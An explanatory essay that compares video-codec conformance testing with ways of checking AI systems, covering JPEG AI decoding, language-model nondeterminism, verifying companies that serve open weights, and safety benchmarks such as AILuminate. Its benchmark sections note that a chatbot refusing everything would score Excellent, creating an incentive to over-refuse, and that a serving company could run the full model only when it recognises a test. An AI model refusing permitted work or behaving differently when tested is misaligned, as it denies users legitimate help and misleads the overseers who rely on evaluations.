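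It can be hard to tell a better format from a better encoder. In the 2010 test on films at normal speed, XviD needed only 4 percent more bits than Elecard, even though XviD uses an older format. *MLVC* (2026) found the same difficulty in neural video compression research, where the reported advantage over H.265 depends substantially on which H.265 encoder and settings researchers use as the baseline.

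### The missing guarantee and why it did little harm

Sullivan and Wiegand, who helped design H.264, write that the standard "provides no guarantees of end-to-end reproduction quality". In 2010, a buyer who chose an encoder by the H.264 label alone could have ended up with one that needed 43 percent more bits than x264 for the same SSIM, and would have had no grounds for complaint under the standard.

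Leaving the encoder open seems to have been acceptable mostly because bad video quality is visible. Viewers can see when a picture breaks into blocks. They rarely choose the encoder, but the broadcasters and streaming companies that do can watch the result too. These companies can also compare it with the original to measure differences too small to see, and they have a reason to, since they pay for the bits they use.

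Encoding mistakes also usually do little harm and can be reversed. If a film looks poor, the company can encode it again with better settings, as long as it has kept the original. But if a security camera's encoder smooths away a number plate and nobody has stored the uncompressed picture, the detail is lost. A buyer with that use in mind should ask for more than H.264 conformance.

Nobody had to force encoder makers to meet the standard either, because an encoder has almost no customers if ordinary players can't decode its bitstreams.

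The format also limits the damage a bad encoder can do. A conforming bitstream can contain only a video of limited size and bit rate, plus some messages about it. Sullivan and Wiegand explain that the option of sending a block's samples raw exists partly so that no block needs many more bits than its uncompressed version. A malicious file might exploit a bug in a decoder, but if the decoder is built correctly, the worst a conforming bitstream can produce is an unpleasant picture.

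### Which of these conditions hold for AI products

Some faults in AI products are as easy to see as a blurry picture. A reader notices clumsy prose, and a programmer notices code that won't run. But people often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer, and a wrong dose of medicine can be stated as fluently as the right one. Someone turned down for a loan may see only the refusal, not the score behind it. An encoder can calculate *D* because it has the original picture in memory, but there is often nothing similar to compare an AI system's output with. For a legal opinion or a forecast, the right answer may be disputed or not known for years.

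How much harm a mistake does depends more on how the model is used than on the model itself. The same language model might draft a birthday message, which the user can delete, or advise a patient, who may act on the advice before anyone checks it. If an AI system can make payments or delete files, some of its errors will be permanent.

As with H.264, AI developers have a good commercial reason to follow a standard for file formats or interfaces, because they want their weights to run on many chips and other companies' software to be able to call their models. This supports the comparison that treats running a model as decoding. Compatibility doesn't give them a reason to follow a rule about truthful or safe answers, because a model that breaks it will still work with everyone's software. That reason has to come from customers, insurers or the law.

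An output format can limit the kinds of mistake a narrow system makes. A program that sorts X-ray images into "urgent" and "routine" can make only two kinds, though either could be serious. A general language model can write almost anything, and one with access to other programs can also use them to take actions. Developers can restrict the output, for instance by accepting only payment orders with a valid account number and an amount below a ceiling. This caps the loss on each order, but a valid order can still pay the wrong person.

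The school timetable generator does well on all of these criteria. Its faults are mostly visible, the school can run it again, the output has to fit the school's other software, and a bad timetable can do only limited harm. A medical adviser fails on nearly every criterion. If a standard for such a product left quality unspecified, as H.264 does, it would omit what buyers most need from it. The standard would have to set a minimum quality, as MPAI attempts by adding a performance assessment to its conformance tests, and somebody would need a reliable way to measure that quality.

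## Testing whether a neural network is run correctly

If running a model corresponds to decoding, a standard has to define the right output and a way to check a machine's output against it. Engineers have already done this for the small family of neural networks in JPEG AI, a still-image format whose decoder consists mostly of such networks. The Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG), which developed the format, describes it as the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning, meaning its designers trained the encoding and decoding networks together instead of devising a transform by hand.

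### A decoder made of neural networks

A JPEG AI encoder runs the picture through a network that produces 256 numbers for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, 160 for brightness and 96 for colour. The encoder predicts these numbers, subtracts the predictions, rounds the differences and packs them into bits. The decoder unpacks the differences, adds the predictions back and feeds the sums to a "synthesis" network, which reconstructs the picture. H.264 decoders also add corrections to predictions, but JPEG AI uses networks to make the predictions.

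The decoder needs the right weights to do this. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) therefore makes the trained weights "an integral part" of the standard, although they are downloaded separately because of their size. *Overview of Variable Rate Coding in JPEG AI* (2025) describes four sets of weights, each trained for a different balance between picture quality and file size.

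JPEG AI leaves developers as free to design encoders as H.264 does. Esenlik, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* that an encoder conforms if its output follows the format and its limits, and that the two encoders in the reference software are not binding. A developer can train a different encoding network or tune one to a single photograph.

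The standard also allows three synthesis networks for the same file, so one JPEG AI file can have three different correct pictures, depending on the decoder. The networks take about 13,000, 28,000 and 215,000 multiplications per pixel, so a cheap phone can use the lightest and a powerful graphics card the heaviest. Esenlik and colleagues tested the three with the more thorough of the two encoders and found that they needed 13.9, 19.7 and 27 percent fewer bits than H.266, the successor to H.265, averaged over seven measures of quality.

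JPEG AI is an easier case than the one in the first comparison, where the weights correspond to the bitstream and a conforming machine would have to run any weights it receives. In JPEG AI the weights are part of the decoder, so a manufacturer only has to run a few known networks correctly. Even so, JPEG AI's designers had trouble getting different machines to produce matching results.

### How a small error can ruin a picture

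The problem first arises in entropy coding, the step that encodes numbers as bits. An entropy coder gives likely values short codes and unlikely values long ones, so the encoder and the decoder must use the same probabilities. In JPEG AI, the encoding and decoding machines each run a network that calculates most of these probabilities from a small amount of information at the start of the file.

Suppose a message contains only the symbols A and B, and the encoder's network gives A a probability of 0.62. One kind of entropy coder turns the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The decoder reads A if the number is below 0.62 and B otherwise. It then stretches the chosen part of the range, either 0 to 0.62 or 0.62 to 1, to run from 0 to 1, and reads the next symbol the same way. The table shows how the number 0.615 is decoded when the decoder's network computes the correct probability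 and when it computes 0.61 instead.

| Symbol | Decoder using 0.62 | Decoder using 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.615, so A | 0.615, so B |
| Second | 0.992, so B | 0.013, so A |
| Third | 0.979, so B | 0.021, so A |
| Fourth | 0.944, so B | 0.034, so A |

The encoder sent ABBB, but the second decoder reads BAAA, getting every symbol wrong even though its probability was off by only 0.01. JPEG AI uses a related coder that works with whole numbers and lookup tables, but it also requires the encoder and decoder to use the same probabilities.

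Real discrepancies between machines are much smaller, perhaps in the seventh decimal place, and most change nothing. But a high-definition picture has 8,160 blocks of 256 numbers each, about two million in all, and one misread number may be enough to damage the picture. In many learned formats, the damage also spreads in a second way. *Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the decoder calculates later probabilities partly from the symbols it has already decoded, so a wrong symbol makes those probabilities wrong too. *Quantized Decoder in Learned Image Compression for Deterministic Reconstruction* (2023) mentions "totally corrupted images" in tests across different machines.

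Most neural networks can tolerate this kind of error. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a small numerical difference in an image classifier usually changes the scores only slightly. If a picture scores 0.93 for "cat" on one machine and 0.9300001 on another, both machines still label it a cat.

### Making one stage exact

Neural networks normally calculate in floating point, a format that stores a limited number of significant digits together with the position of the point. Machines can differ in how they round and in the order in which they add. JPEG AI avoids both problems in the entropy stage by using only whole numbers there. In each layer of the network, the decoder multiplies the inputs *x* by the weights *w*, adds them up with a constant *b*, and divides by a power of two:

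*R* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

output = ⌊*R* / 2^*p*⌋

A chip can add the terms of *R* in any order and get the same sum, provided that the sum never becomes too large for the chip to store. To prevent that, the decoder first clips every input to a range from −*d* to *d* − 1. The weighted part of the sum then can't exceed *d* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. *JPEG AI*, a tutorial by Ascenso, Alshina and Karabutov (2025), who worked on the standard, gives an example in which *d* is 2^16 and the total must stay below 2^32, so the absolute values of the weights that feed one output may add up to no more than 2^16. The committee can check this once, when it fixes the weights, and no picture can then cause an overflow.

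A network whose weights are stored as whole numbers can still give different results on different chips. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes a network with whole-number weights and inputs that still used a few floating-point steps to rescale the results between layers. The developers couldn't be sure that every chip would round these steps in the same way. He et al. replace each scaling factor with a whole number divided by a power of two, so 0.3 becomes 77/256. To scale 1,000, a chip multiplies by 77 and divides by 256, which gives 301 after rounding. The exact answer is 300, but every chip gets 301, and the entropy decoder needs them to agree.

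This precision makes compression only slightly less efficient. *Device Interoperability for Learned Image Compression with Weights and Activations Quantization* (2022) reports that the method of He and colleagues needed 0.35 percent more bits on a common set of test photographs than the same network did in floating point.

Unlike H.264, the first version of JPEG AI does not require the whole decoder to be exact. Its largest networks come after the entropy stage, and the heaviest of them uses operations, such as exponentials and square roots, that are hard to carry out exactly on every chip. Esenlik and colleagues write that the committee deliberately left out exact reconstruction to give manufacturers more freedom in building decoders.

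Small errors are less of a problem in a still picture than in a film, because they can't carry over into later pictures. JPEG XL, another format for still pictures, also allows them. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) describes conformance tests that limit both the largest error in any sample and the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

### Three places to check a JPEG AI decoder

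A tester can compare a JPEG AI decoder with the reference at three points in the decoding process. The names come from Ascenso and colleagues, and the error is the mean squared difference from the reference values.

| Conformance point | What the tester compares | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The unpacked numbers, at the end of entropy decoding | None |
| Weak | The sums of prediction and correction, before the synthesis network | Below a small limit |
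| "Weaker" | The picture from the synthesis network | Below a larger limit |

The weak point is there because all three synthesis networks start from the same sums, as would any that the committee adds later. If those sums are nearly right, each network has a good input. The last point lets the manufacturer convert the synthesis network to whatever number format suits the chip.

JPEG (2025) reported in November 2025 that the conformance part had passed its vote and was going to publication. The ITU approved its own edition, T.840.4, on 13 June 2026 and lists it as in force. The draft that Esenlik and colleagues describe defines a set of tests for each profile and level, and a decoder that passes them all counts as compliant. H.264's definition of conformance is broader because it covers every valid bitstream, including those not in the tests.

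The committee also decided that if the same file gives different pictures on an ordinary processor and a graphics card, the difference should be no more than about 0.5 percent in BD-rate, the average difference in bits at equal quality. Because this is an average, the limit can be met even when some pictures are much worse. If one picture in fifty needed 20 percent more bits for the same quality and the rest were unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.4 percent. The limit was useful for choosing a design, but a buyer who cares about every picture also needs the limits at the conformance points.

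The committee applied the same 0.5 percent limit in a cross-check in 2022, when it called for proposals for the new format. Each team decoded another team's files and measured their size and quality. A proposal passed if these results differed from its own team's by less than 0.5 percent in BD-rate and no decoder crashed. Of the ten entries that Ascenso and colleagues list, five failed. One of these needed 3.1 percent fewer bits than H.266, and the other four needed between 7.2 and 51.2 percent more. The three entries with the best compression all passed, so good compression was compatible with agreement between machines. Still, half of the entries failed even though the test was limited to one type of network and the teams knew it was coming, so anyone writing a similar standard for AI models in general should expect many first attempts to fail.

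The project also tested the format on real devices during development. Its members wrote a decoder for a Huawei phone to find design problems early and to check that different machines gave the same results. In another test, they used a small single-board computer to decode files produced on an Nvidia graphics card.

### Why a language model's answers vary

Language models have a similar problem with small numerical differences, and they usually run entirely in floating point. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which it rounds to 101:

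(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

Real chips keep more digits, but language models often run in formats with only two or three significant decimal digits for the weights, and each pass through a large model includes billions of additions. Engineers can't simply declare one order of addition correct, because chips get their speed from splitting long sums into pieces and adding the pieces at the same time, and the best way to split them depends on the chip.

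How a sum is computed also depends on how busy the server is. A company that serves a language model processes requests from many users together in batches. When a batch is small, the software may split each long sum among several parts of the chip to keep them all in use. When the batch is large, each part has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. The sums for the same question can therefore be computed differently at noon and at midnight, and the user cannot control this.

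The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally two candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) have almost the same probability. If one machine computes 0.4001 for "large" and 0.4000 for "big", and another computes the reverse, they write different words even if both always take the most probable one. Each machine then continues from its own text, so the rest of the two answers may have little in common. This resembles the failure in entropy decoding, except that both answers may be good.

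Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To remove deliberate randomness, it set the software to take the most probable token at every step, and it let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

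The researchers then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a much smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first version of the new operations and 42 seconds with an improved version.

The experiment is good evidence that most of this variation is an engineering choice, which a company can remove if it accepts slower answers. However, it covers only one server set-up. A different chip may add numbers in another order or round differently, so a standard that required identical answers everywhere would have to fix the order and the rounding for every manufacturer. H.264 did that for a few dozen simple operations. A standard for language models would have to prescribe how chips split up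 sums, which designers now change with each generation. That would give up some of the freedom the standard was supposed to protect.

### Checking operations within a tolerance

A standard for running models can instead accept small differences, as the widely used ONNX format already does. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open file format that lets a developer train a network with one company's software and run it with another's. Facebook and Microsoft started it in 2017. An ONNX file contains the network's weights and a list of the operations to perform, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or taking the largest value in a row.

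The ONNX project publishes small tests for these operations. Each comes with inputs and expected outputs, and anyone who writes software to run ONNX files can use them to check it. With the project's usual settings, an output *y* passes if its distance from the expected value *r* satisfies

|*y* − *r*| ≤ 0.0000001 + 0.001 × |*r*|

If the expected value is 2, for example, any result from about 1.998 to 2.002 passes. The very small constant is needed when the expected value is at or near zero, because a purely relative limit would allow almost no error there.

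Like H.264's test bitstreams, these tests help engineers locate a fault, but they can't guarantee that a whole network will be accurate. If a network had 100 layers and each made its output 0.1 percent too large, the final result could be about 10 percent too large (1.001^100 ≈ 1.105), even though every layer had passed. This is a pessimistic case, because errors in practice go in both directions and mostly cancel, and many networks rescale their numbers along the way. A standard would still need tests of complete models as well as single operations.

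Unlike H.264, a standard for running neural networks would also need a carefully chosen tolerance. A limit that is too tight would exclude fast chips whose results differ harmlessly, while one that is too loose would accept software that takes unacceptable shortcuts.

### Checking companies that serve open weights

Many companies run models whose weights someone else has published. Customers send them text and pay by the token, but can't see how the model runs. A company can save money by storing the weights with fewer digits (another use of quantisation), or it can make an honest mistake in the surrounding software.

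The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Customers of some other companies running the model found that it was worse at using tools, which are other programs it can call, such as a search engine or a calendar. Moonshot responded with a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025), which sends the same requests to each company and to Moonshot's own service. The test compares how often the model calls a tool and checks whether each call has the required form, so a calendar call that leaves out the date, for instance, would fail.

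In an early round of 2,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made more than 500 tool calls, all in the correct form. The worst-performing company, running the same weights, made fewer than 100. Rounding errors can't plausibly explain a gap of that size, since they mostly affect near-ties. Moonshot mostly advised the companies to fix their software, for example by using a recent version of the program that runs the model and handling the labels of earlier tool calls correctly. A standard that fixed only the weights and the arithmetic would have missed these faults. It would also have to fix how software turns a conversation into the model's input and how it recognises a tool call in the output.

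Moonshot later scored the decisions with a measure called F1. Let *a* be the number of requests on which both services call a tool, *b* the number on which only the company's service does, and *c* the number on which only Moonshot's does:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 requests, the company's service calls one on 450, and 400 requests are common to both groups. Then *a* is 400, *b* is 50, *c* is 100, and F1 is 800/950, or 84 percent. Moonshot set its pass marks well below 100 percent because a perfect score is unrealistic when even its own service doesn't make every decision the same way twice. The test covers only tool use, so a company could pass it and still run the model badly on long documents or in Portuguese.

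A more general method compares all the text that two services produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin set it out in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends a set of prompts several times to the service and several times to a trusted copy of the model. If both run the same model with the same settings, texts from different sources should resemble each other as much as texts from the same source do. With *k* as a measure of how similar two texts are, the test calculates

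average *k* within the service's texts + average *k* within the trusted texts − 2 × average *k* between the two groups

The result should be close to zero if the models are the same. For *k*, Gao and colleagues found that simply counting the positions where two texts have the same character or token worked well. To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the texts between the groups many times and see how often a shuffled result is at least as large.

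With an average of ten texts per prompt, the test detected typical changes to a model, such as quantisation, with a median probability of 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave text that differed from what the published weights produce. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference. A service would fail whether it had quantised the model to save money or added a helpful standing instruction.

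*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets much more information from each answer by removing most of the randomness. When software picks the next token at random, it uses a number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the company and the tester agree on the seed, the tester can rerun the model on the company's text and work out which token it should have chosen at each step. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so when the company's token differs from the expected one, the tester can measure the gap between their totals. If the tester's totals are 5.20 for "large" and 5.19 for "big", and the company's answer has "big", rounding can easily explain the difference. If the total for "big" were only 2, rounding could not explain it.

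Karvonen and colleagues added up these gaps and could distinguish a model quantised to four bits per weight from a correct run almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or perhaps 200 words. They also describe a version that needed only two tokens, in which the company sends a compressed record of the network's internal values. However, this version requires the company to do extra work and the tester to trust the company to agree on a format.

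This method comes closer to H.264 conformance testing than the others because it has a reference, a definite expected result for each step and an allowance for rounding. It can also check answers that real customers have already received, as long as someone has kept the text and the seed. That matters because a company that recognises a test could run the full model for the tester and a cheaper one for everyone else, saving money on every customer request. In H.264 testing, a decoder that recognised the test bitstreams was mostly a theoretical worry. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone had trouble detecting subtle changes to the model and services that swapped in a different model for only some requests.

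However, the tester needs a copy of the weights. Anyone can get one for Llama or Kimi. If a developer keeps the weights secret, it would have to run the reference itself or give an auditor access, and customers would have to trust whichever ran it.

### What a pass establishes

The first comparison holds up fairly well. Once the weights, input, settings and surrounding software are fixed, there is a result for a machine to match, and several methods exist for checking the match. Requiring it to be bit-exact is usually impractical, so a standard would have to specify how much difference it allows and at which points, as JPEG AI does. Developers could train their models however they liked.

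A pass would show that a machine or a company ran the stated weights faithfully on the cases tested. This is useful to a business that has chosen a model after careful trials, because trials on one company's service are weak evidence about another's if the second runs the model differently. The same is true of safety tests. If a developer finds that its model reliably refuses to help make a weapon, that finding applies to other services only if they run the same weights in the same way. Even then, only the refusal rate carries over, since individual answers can vary.

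A model can pass these tests even if its weights are bad. A medical model that recommends ten times the safe dose would pass every test in this section if each machine reproduced that recommendation correctly. A company that noticed the error and added a filter to block it could fail, because its output would no longer match. To find out whether the model recommends safe doses, someone has to test the recommendations themselves.

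## Testing how AI systems behave

The second comparison treats the AI system as the decoder, with a standard that prescribes the system's responses and leaves its training open. Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence (MPAI) already writes similar standards.

### A conformance test for company forecasts

An MPAI standard divides an application into modules. It specifies what each module does, the format of its input and output data, and how the modules connect. Developers decide how to implement each module. Under MPAI's *Compression and Understanding of Financial Data* (2021), a module may use AI or ordinary data processing, and may run in software, hardware or both. If developers choose a neural network, they can generally train it on any data and by any method.

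The 2021 document contains the conformance test for software that forecasts how a company will fare over the next 36 months. Testers check the software's five modules one at a time and then as a chain.

| Part tested | Output | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Financial assessment | Ratios and indexes from the company's accounts | 0.01 |
| Governance assessment | Indexes of how the company is organised | 0.01 |
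| Risk matrix | A table of the company's own estimates of its cyber and earthquake risks | Not tested |
| Prediction | The probability of default, and a score for the company's organisation | 0.01 |
| Perturbation | The probability of an interruption to business, given the default probability and the risks | 0.01 |
| Whole chain | The default probability, the organisation score and the interruption probability | 8 percent |

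The tester feeds in data from nine companies and compares each output with a file of expected values from MPAI. If the file gives a company a default probability of 0.30, the prediction module should return a figure between 0.29 and 0.31. This module gets its input from MPAI's files and not from the modules before it, so a failure shows which module is at fault, much as H.264's test bitstreams do. The looser limit for the whole chain presumably allows for small errors that build up from module to module.

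For the financial module, this works about as well as it does in H.264, because the standard specifies how to compute each ratio and there is a right answer. But no formula gives the true probability that a company will default, so the expected value has to be a model's estimate, presumably from MPAI's own reference software. The test therefore measures agreement with that model, not with what later happened to the nine companies. A developer with a better forecaster would fail if its probabilities for these companies differed from MPAI's by more than 0.01. Developers may train the module as they like, but that freedom is of little use if they must produce much the same forecasts.

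### Why MPAI added a performance assessment

In its governance rules, MPAI (2025) accepts that conformity "does not fully cover all important aspects" of a product based on AI. A face recognition module could accept images and return names in the right formats but still name the wrong person. MPAI therefore added a separate performance assessment. It can cover how well a module does its task, how well it works under heavy loads and over long periods, and how far users can rely on it with data outside its stated scope. It can also cover bias, the countries where the module is legal to use, and compliance with a chosen ethical standard. Each assessment specification must list the characteristics it covers and supply procedures and data for measuring them.

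Products can reach one of three levels. A Level 1 product runs correctly in MPAI's general software framework. A Level 2 product also conforms to the standard for its application, such as company forecasting. A Level 3 product must also score above a minimum grade from an assessor appointed by MPAI. The assessor may be a company that makes similar products, but it may not assess its own.

MPAI's reference software doesn't have to pass any part of the performance assessment, because it is only meant as an example of a technically correct product. Anyone can get MPAI's conformance test data, but the performance test data may be available only from a qualified third party, such as an assessor.

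MPAI's scheme is a plausible way to add quality to conformance, but it is hard to judge how well it works in practice. In 2021 MPAI was still setting up the MPAI Store, which is supposed to test and distribute products, and was keeping the test files on its website in the meantime. The 2025 rules describe the Store's duties in some detail, but they list no products at any level and no completed assessments, so they are not evidence that developers have adopted the scheme.

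### Requests with many good answers

H.264 has an ideal test oracle because the standard determines the correct output. But if someone asks a chatbot to write to their landlord about a broken boiler, there are far too many good letters for any document to list.

If *A*(*x*) is the set of acceptable responses to an input *x*, a system *f* passes on that input when

*f*(*x*) ∈ *A*(*x*)

For a decoder, *A*(*x*) has exactly one member, so the tester only has to compare two files. For the letter, the tester needs a person, a keyword filter or another AI system to judge whether the response belongs to *A*(*x*), and any of them can be wrong. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

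Testers can make an AI system's output easier to judge by asking a narrower question about it. For example, checking whether a letter contains a threat of violence is fairly easy, while judging whether the letter is good is hard. But the narrower test covers only a small part of what the user wanted. Some AI tasks, however, have one right answer from the start.

### Face recognition, where the answer is known

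The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for many years without examining how the software works. It can do this because two photos either show the same person or they don't, so the software's answers can be marked right or wrong.

Developers send NIST finished face recognition software with the trained model built in, and NIST runs it as a black box. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that NIST neither trains the software nor supplies training photos. The software may not adapt to the photos it processes or contact a server. In a related video test, developers wrap their software in an interface that NIST publishes and send it encrypted, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

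NIST first runs a small set of images to confirm that the software gives the same outputs on its computers as on the developer's. The first comparison calls for this kind of check, but here it only prepares for the real test.

The real test needs photos whose subjects NIST can already match up. The main collection for one 2019 report held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, according to NIST. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and a score at or above some threshold counts as a match. This produces two kinds of error:

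false non-match rate = same-person pairs below the threshold / all same-person pairs

false match rate = different-person pairs at or above the threshold / all different-person pairs

A higher threshold reduces false matches and increases misses. A developer could lower either rate by letting the other rise, so NIST compares the miss rates of different algorithms at the same false match rate, by default one in a million.

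By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to this one-to-one test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ranked 112th on a set of border photos missed 1.08 percent of same-person pairs. At that rate, an airport's software would fail to recognise about 1,080 of 100,000 honest travellers. A separate test measures how well algorithms search a large collection for one face. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one of the best algorithms in that test, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15 percent in 2024, with false alarms in one search per thousand.

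NIST publishes error rates for whole collections, types of photo and particular groups of people, along with the software's speed and memory use. It sets no pass mark, so buyers decide what is good enough. The developers keep their methods secret, but the results are still comparable across hundreds of products. This test comes closer than any other existing test of AI behaviour to what a standard modelled on H.264 would need.

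NIST's test works because it measures only how well software compares photos, not what people do with the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026 after face recognition named the wrong person. One woman, eight months pregnant, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the police had surveillance footage showing that the suspect was not pregnant. Better software might have prevented the false match, but no test of an algorithm covers the police's failure to rule her out using the footage.

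### AILuminate, where machines do the grading

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots, which are much more open-ended products. It is run by MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers that began with speed tests for AI hardware. The test checks only whether a chatbot gives a harmful response to a request designed to elicit one.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a chatbot safety benchmark that covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them. A practice set of the same size comes from the same pool. Some prompts ask for the harmful material outright, and others use a simple pretext, such as a claim that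 the user is a safety researcher. None comes from an expert who adapts each attempt to the chatbot's last answer.

People read only a small sample of the responses. For the rest, MLCommons uses a panel of language models, some of them specially trained, to judge each response against written guidelines. Three human raters labeled each training example, and the majority label was used. MLCommons does not disclose which models are on the panel or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer who knew could filter a system's responses through the same panel and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

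The graders can also be more or less strict. A grader that gives a response a probability *p* of being unsafe has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

*H* is 0.06 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. MLCommons can use a threshold on *H* to treat uncertain verdicts differently from confident ones, for instance by counting an uncertain "safe" as unsafe. In choosing how to combine the verdicts, it prioritized catching as many harmful responses as possible and getting repeatable results.

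Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring chatbots with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of all responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
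| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

An Excellent chatbot could therefore give no more than 12 violating responses in the official test. None of the 15 systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, all from 2024, met this limit. Four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The one rated Poor was OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons included as a control because its makers had done less to make it safe.

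Two of the systems, from the French company Mistral, got a Fair on their own and a Good when a filter checked their output. The test does not distinguish between a developer who trains a model to refuse and one who blocks its worst answers afterwards. A standard that leaves the method open should work like this, but the grade then applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and filters. MLCommons forbids companies to advertise a result for a system that differs from the one tested.

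### What the AILuminate grades leave out

A grade of "Good" means a system is about as safe as the reference, not that it is safe in absolute terms. In the charts for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test using attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, the band for "Good" covers systems with 7.7 to 23.1 percent violating responses. Of the 39 systems tested, 35 got a lower grade under these attacks than on ordinary harmful requests.

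According to Ghosh and colleagues, errors by the graders are the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. The preference for strictness produces many false alarms. If *t* is the true share of violating responses, *a* the share of those that the graders miss, and *b* the share of harmless responses that they wrongly flag, the measured share is

*t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*

Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference system's score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on grades. It doesn't remove the effect, though. Suppose the graders catch every harmful response but also flag 3 percent of harmless ones. The figures in this table are invented.

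| System | True violations | Measured violations | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.97% | 0.5, Very Good | 0.80, Good |
| Reference | 2% | 4.94% | 1, Good | 1, Good |
| B | 8% | 10.76% | 4, Poor | 2.18, Fair |

The false alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so the difference between systems looks smaller than it is. A chatbot with no violations would be measured at a 3 percent violation rate and could not be graded Excellent. The real error rates may be lower, but Ghosh and colleagues accept that the margin of error for a system can span more than one grade. MLCommons should account for this in the simple risk label for buyers that it announced in February 2026.

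Another, more basic weakness is that the test doesn't penalize needless refusals. Every prompt is an invitation to do harm, so a program that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would never violate the guidelines. With accurate graders, it would be rated Excellent despite being useless. An H.264 encoder that compresses nothing can also conform, but nobody has a reason to build one, whereas a company that wants a high safety grade has a reason to make its chatbot refuse too much.

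Under the rule for specialist advice, graders check only whether a response gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice and whether it carries a disclaimer. The guidelines tell them not to consider whether the advice is true, so a chatbot that recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine and told the user to consult a doctor could pass. The rule is understandable, because a grader checking accuracy would need to know the right dose, and for many questions the right answer depends on the patient. But a high grade is not evidence that a chatbot's medical advice is correct.

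### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets numerical limits for similar products. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern breaches of "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasions of privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medical information, content that is badly inaccurate or does not help the user.

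An assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. It must cover all 31 types, with at least 50 questions for each type in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The standard doesn't supply the questions, so two assessors could use quite different banks, whereas H.264 testers all start from the same published bitstreams.

The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions and has people check the answers, then draws at least 1,000 questions and checks the answers with keywords or classification software. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and pass. AILuminate's limit for an Excellent rating is far lower, at 0.1 percent, but the two tests use different questions and definitions of harm, so comparing the limits is little help in judging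 which test is harder.

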